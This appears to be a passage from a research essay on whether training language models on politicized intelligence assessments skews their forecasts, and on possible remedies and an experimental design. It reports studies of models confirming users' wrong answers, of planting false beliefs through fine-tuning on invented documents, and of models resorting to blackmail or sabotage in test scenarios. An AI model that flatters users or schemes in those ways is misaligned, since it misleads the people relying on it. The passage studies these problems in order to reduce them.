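Ghiasvand and colleagues tested systematic errors with one reliable annotator and two unreliable ones. The average gain for their mid-sized model fell from 10.5 points with random errors to 5.1 with systematic ones. But each annotator's errors followed a different pattern, which is easier to handle than an assumption that all the annotators share. An older method, Dawid-Skene, estimates every annotator's pattern of errors before training begins. With this mix of annotators on a set of four-option questions, it produced a model with 19.4% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, compared with 56.6% for REALM.

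Some methods are designed to treat expert agreement as a sign of truth. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) predicted which calls to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline the workers would almost never investigate, and added those calls to the training data as safe. This hardly changed the results on real data, because workers were seldom that consistent in dismissing calls. It helped in a simulation where the researchers had made the confident dismissals correct. They left the problem of shared misconceptions to future work. The same method would treat the agencies' shared assumption as fact if it were applied to prewar assessments of Iraq.

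A developer could reduce double counting by treating all judgments that rest on the same source or copy the same paper as a single vote. Much of the apparent agreement about the aluminum tubes would then count as one CIA analyst's opinion. This would not remove an assumption that analysts had each absorbed separately from the same history. A developer could find such an assumption only by comparing the judgments with verified cases.

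### Threats that only some officials checked

If some officials investigate more readily than others, the difference can reveal something about the cases nobody checked. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* requires that chance largely determine who handles a case, as when courts assign judges at random. Its formula for two officials with similar cases reduces to

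estimated rate = (difference in threats found) / (difference in cases checked)

Suppose one official inspects 40% of her sites and finds weapons at 20% of all her sites. A second inspects 80% of his sites and finds weapons at 28% of all his sites. The formula gives 8/40, or 20%, which must be too low because the second official has already found weapons at 28% of his sites. Both officials inspected the most suspicious sites first, so the second official's extra inspections covered less suspicious ones. The formula is exact only if the difference in the officials' willingness to inspect is unrelated to any hidden signs of danger.

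According to the paper, such assumptions are too strong for many uses, so it derives upper and lower bounds instead. Here the second official left 20% of his sites unchecked, so the true rate is between 28% (if none of them hold weapons) and 48% (if all of them do).

This could work for routine collection requests that rotate among duty teams, but not for a decision to invade or bomb, because there is only one president and no comparable official was assigned similar cases by chance.

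Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, address archives that record every unchecked case as negative, such as hospital records in which an untested patient counts as healthy. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the tested patients.
2. Estimate each patient's chance of being tested.
3. Give each untested patient a provisional probability of illness in place of the recorded "healthy".
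4. Retrain, lowering the probability most for untested patients whom doctors would usually have tested, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

In simulations and a sepsis task based on hospital records, this method narrowed the differences in performance between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. It assumes that, among patients with the same other characteristics, group membership affects who gets tested but not who is ill. A country's identity violates that assumption because it affects both whether leaders order inspections and how likely weapons are. The method also provides no information about kinds of cases that nobody ever checked.

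### Dissents and source tags

A developer could also leave the labels unchanged and mark where they came from. The agency might put "leaders had committed to this conclusion" above politicized records during training, and "no commitment" in every later prompt. In the earlier example, where half of the records were politicized, a model that learned the distinction perfectly would give the honest 30%. If the agency had recognized only half of the politicized records, the unmarked records would average 43%, compared with 50% if it used no tags.

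Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can use such tags. They attached random strings to training text to indicate whether it was useful. In further fine-tuning, the models learned more from text with the "useful" tag, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Tags such as "firsthand source" or "single unconfirmed report" might work similarly if they tracked accuracy.

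A tag may change when a model mentions a claim without changing whether the model accepts it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, mixed with ordinary web text. Starting each invented document with a tag made the model less likely to raise the claim in unrelated conversations, but did not greatly weaken its belief, as measured by its answers. The tag was neutral, with no warning that the text was false.

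The researchers also told the finished model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. This only slightly reduced its belief in the false claims, except for those that contradicted basic knowledge. Politicized assessments usually make plausible claims, so a warning added after training would probably do little to reduce a model's belief in them.

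A dissent gives the model more to learn from than a warning does, because it contains a rival argument. A training example about Iraq's aluminum tubes could place the Energy Department's rocket explanation beside the majority's judgment. But the model might learn to write a dissenting paragraph without adjusting its probability estimate to reflect it. Nobody appears to have measured whether restoring dissents to the training data improves calibration.

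### Rewarding disagreement with a mistaken user

A model can learn to agree with users from examples in which the users are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set in which users offer correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirms them. After training, the model also confirmed wrong answers. An archive in which officials were usually right and analysts usually agreed with them could have the same effect, even if it contained no politicized records.

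One remedy, described in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), trains the model on pairs of prompts. The first is a plain question, and the second adds that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. The model learns to respond to the second as it did to the first. This would help with sycophancy but not with a skewed institutional prior, since every official would then get the same skewed answer.

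Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* that models trained to resist users may become stubborn, rejecting correct information and defending their own mistakes. Their method instead rewards each reasoning step that makes the model more certain of the right answer, and they report that it improved truthfulness by 31.9% to 46.4%. The method needs a known right answer, which intelligence questions often lack.

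Common tests can miss stubbornness. Blank and colleagues challenged models in 11 ways on 1,000 questions that every model had answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. A training set for intelligence would need examples of officials who are wrong, officials who are right and officials who bring new evidence. As a useful precaution, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) balances 1,000 training pairs across both directions of opinion so that the model does not learn to always disagree. It also trains a comparison model on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled.

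Shapira and colleagues propose limiting preference training so that it cannot make a model more sycophantic. They derive the model that meets this limit and is closest to what the training would normally produce. If earlier fine-tuning on politicized records had already made the model sycophantic, this limit would let it stay that way.

### Teaching the reasons behind a standard

An agency could fine-tune only on assessments that comply with ICD 203, but examples of compliance may not teach a model when or why to comply. Anthropic had this problem when training Claude to behave ethically. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in fictional scenarios where a model could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehavior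 only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, misbehavior fell to about 3%.

Another training set, less similar to the test, consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well on the test as about 85 million tokens of explained scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

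An intelligence version might describe a junior analyst whose deputy director wants "likely" changed to "very likely" without new evidence. The answer would explain how the change could mislead a reader and how to record the disagreement. Anthropic's results suggest that training on such examples would carry over to unfamiliar kinds of pressure better than training on well-sourced assessments would.

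The likely weak point is that training a model in good conduct may not make it well calibrated. A model could explain perfectly why exaggeration is wrong and still give wrong estimates of how often coups succeed. The quality of the advice also matters. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match its written principles, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. They do not fully understand why some of their methods work. An agency also could not simply take the reasons from its archive, because politicized assessments contain reasons too.

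### Designing the missing experiment

A direct test would start with several copies of one model and fine-tune each on different declassified records.

| Copy | Training records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Measures the original model's habits |
| Uncontested | Assessments with no sign of pressure | Measures the effect of fine-tuning on any assessments |
| Contested | Assessments with documented pressure | Measures the effect of politicization |
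| Dissents restored | The contested assessments, with objections and deleted passages put back | Tests a remedy |
| Planted slant | The uncontested assessments, with one office's probabilities raised | Checks that the test can detect a known slant |

The training sets should match in subject, period, length and number of training passes. They should also contain the same share of conclusions that proved wrong. Inquiries mostly examine failures, so contested records probably contain more errors than others. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake the effect of ordinary errors for the effect of political pressure. Researchers should classify a record as contested only if they have drafts, cables or similar evidence of interference. Because authorities disagree about which assessments were politicized, researchers should repeat the experiment with rival lists. They should also train each version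 several times, because results vary by chance.

The first test would measure accuracy on new events. Every copy would forecast the same questions from neutral prompts, and researchers would compare Brier scores and calibration after the events resolved. About a thousand questions should be enough, since the GPT-OSS study could distinguish a Brier score difference of 0.013 from chance at the 5% significance level with 965. Some questions should concern the same subjects as the contested records, since an average over all subjects could hide a narrow slant.

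The second test would hold the evidence fixed and change one detail at a time. In one pair of prompts, a neutral office asks a question, and then an official who hopes the answer is "yes" asks the same question. In another pair, the same paragraph is attributed first to a newspaper and then to an intelligence service. Researchers should choose the official's preferred answer at random, so that it is correct about half the time.

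### Keeping hindsight out

Current models were trained on text about the Tet Offensive and the failure to find weapons stockpiles in Iraq. A model tested on those cases could appear well calibrated because it had memorized the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in *Future-as-Label* by using only events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that resolved questions may otherwise appear in pretraining data.

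New test questions solve only part of the problem, because the training records would still cover old cases that the model may already know about. The model might recognize the 2002 Iraq estimate as a famous mistake and learn to imitate it only when writing about 2002. Slocum and colleagues found that the less plausible a claim was to a model beforehand, the less firmly fine-tuning implanted it. An experiment on famous failures could therefore underestimate the effect of training on an agency's secret records, if the model had never read how the cases in them turned out.

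Researchers could reduce the problem by preferring obscure records. Before training, they could give the original model each question and date without the assessment, and exclude cases whose outcome it recalls. Changing names and dates would help less, since a model could still recognize a case from details such as the 60,000 aluminum tubes. Pretraining a model only on text from before the events would be the most thorough solution, but it would be expensive, and the model might be too weak to represent current systems.

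### Reading the results

Suppose the contested copy answers 400 questions twice, once for a neutral office and once for an official with a stated preference. In 48 pairs, its answer changes to the one the official wants. In 16 pairs it changes to the other answer, and in 336 it stays the same. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed, because random variation should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other:

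χ² = (48 − 16)² / (48 + 16) = 1024 / 64 = 16

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 16,000 experiments. The net shift is 32 of 400 answers, or 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

The calculation assumes 400 separate cases. If researchers had written eight versions of each of 50 cases, and all eight always changed together, there would be only six independent changes toward the official and two away. The statistic would fall to 2, which could easily be due to chance.

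Even a value of 16 would not show that politicized records caused the shift, because the original model may already have favored users. Suppose the uncontested copy moves toward the official 30 times and away 18 times, a net shift of 3 points. The contested copy's shift is 5 points larger, but the margin of error on that difference is also about 5 points if the two results are treated as independent. The researchers would need to test more questions before they could attribute the difference to the contested records.

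### Which declassified collections could support it

The CIA's online reading room contains many Cold War estimates, and the National Intelligence Council published a collection of Vietnam estimates in 2005. The State Department's historical series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, includes some of the cables and memoranda related to such assessments.

| Records | Evidence of pressure | Known outcomes | Main difficulty |
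|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet strategic forces, 1960s–1980s | Nixon's complaints, the deleted paragraph and Team B | Later counts of missiles and bombers | Unclear which estimates pressure changed |
| Enemy strength in Vietnam, 1966–68 | Detailed cables | No agreed count | Accuracy is hard to score |
| Iraqi weapons, 1997–2002 | Disputed | Findings of postwar inspections | Few documents, and models know the story |
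| The CIA's withdrawn reports, 2015–21 | Disputed | Mostly not forecasts | Only three reports are public, with redactions |

Estimates of Soviet forces are the best place to start, because they cover many years and include numerical forecasts that researchers can check. The Vietnam records are better for testing whether a model learns to follow a stated preference, since that test does not require an agreed count of enemy forces. Older estimates predate the ICD 203 probability scale, so several readers would have to independently convert the estimates' wording into percentages.

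There may be too few documents for a strong result. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a claim, although repeated training on a smaller set also worked for plausible claims. Researchers could create more examples by splitting each estimate into individual judgments, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian reports.

Declassified estimates also seldom come with the raw reporting behind them. Without that reporting, a model can learn which conclusion analysts reached, but not how they departed from the evidence. The Senate's Iraq report is a partial exception because it describes much of the underlying reporting. An intelligence agency could run the full experiment on its own classified files, which may still include the reporting, the drafts and the reviewers' comments.
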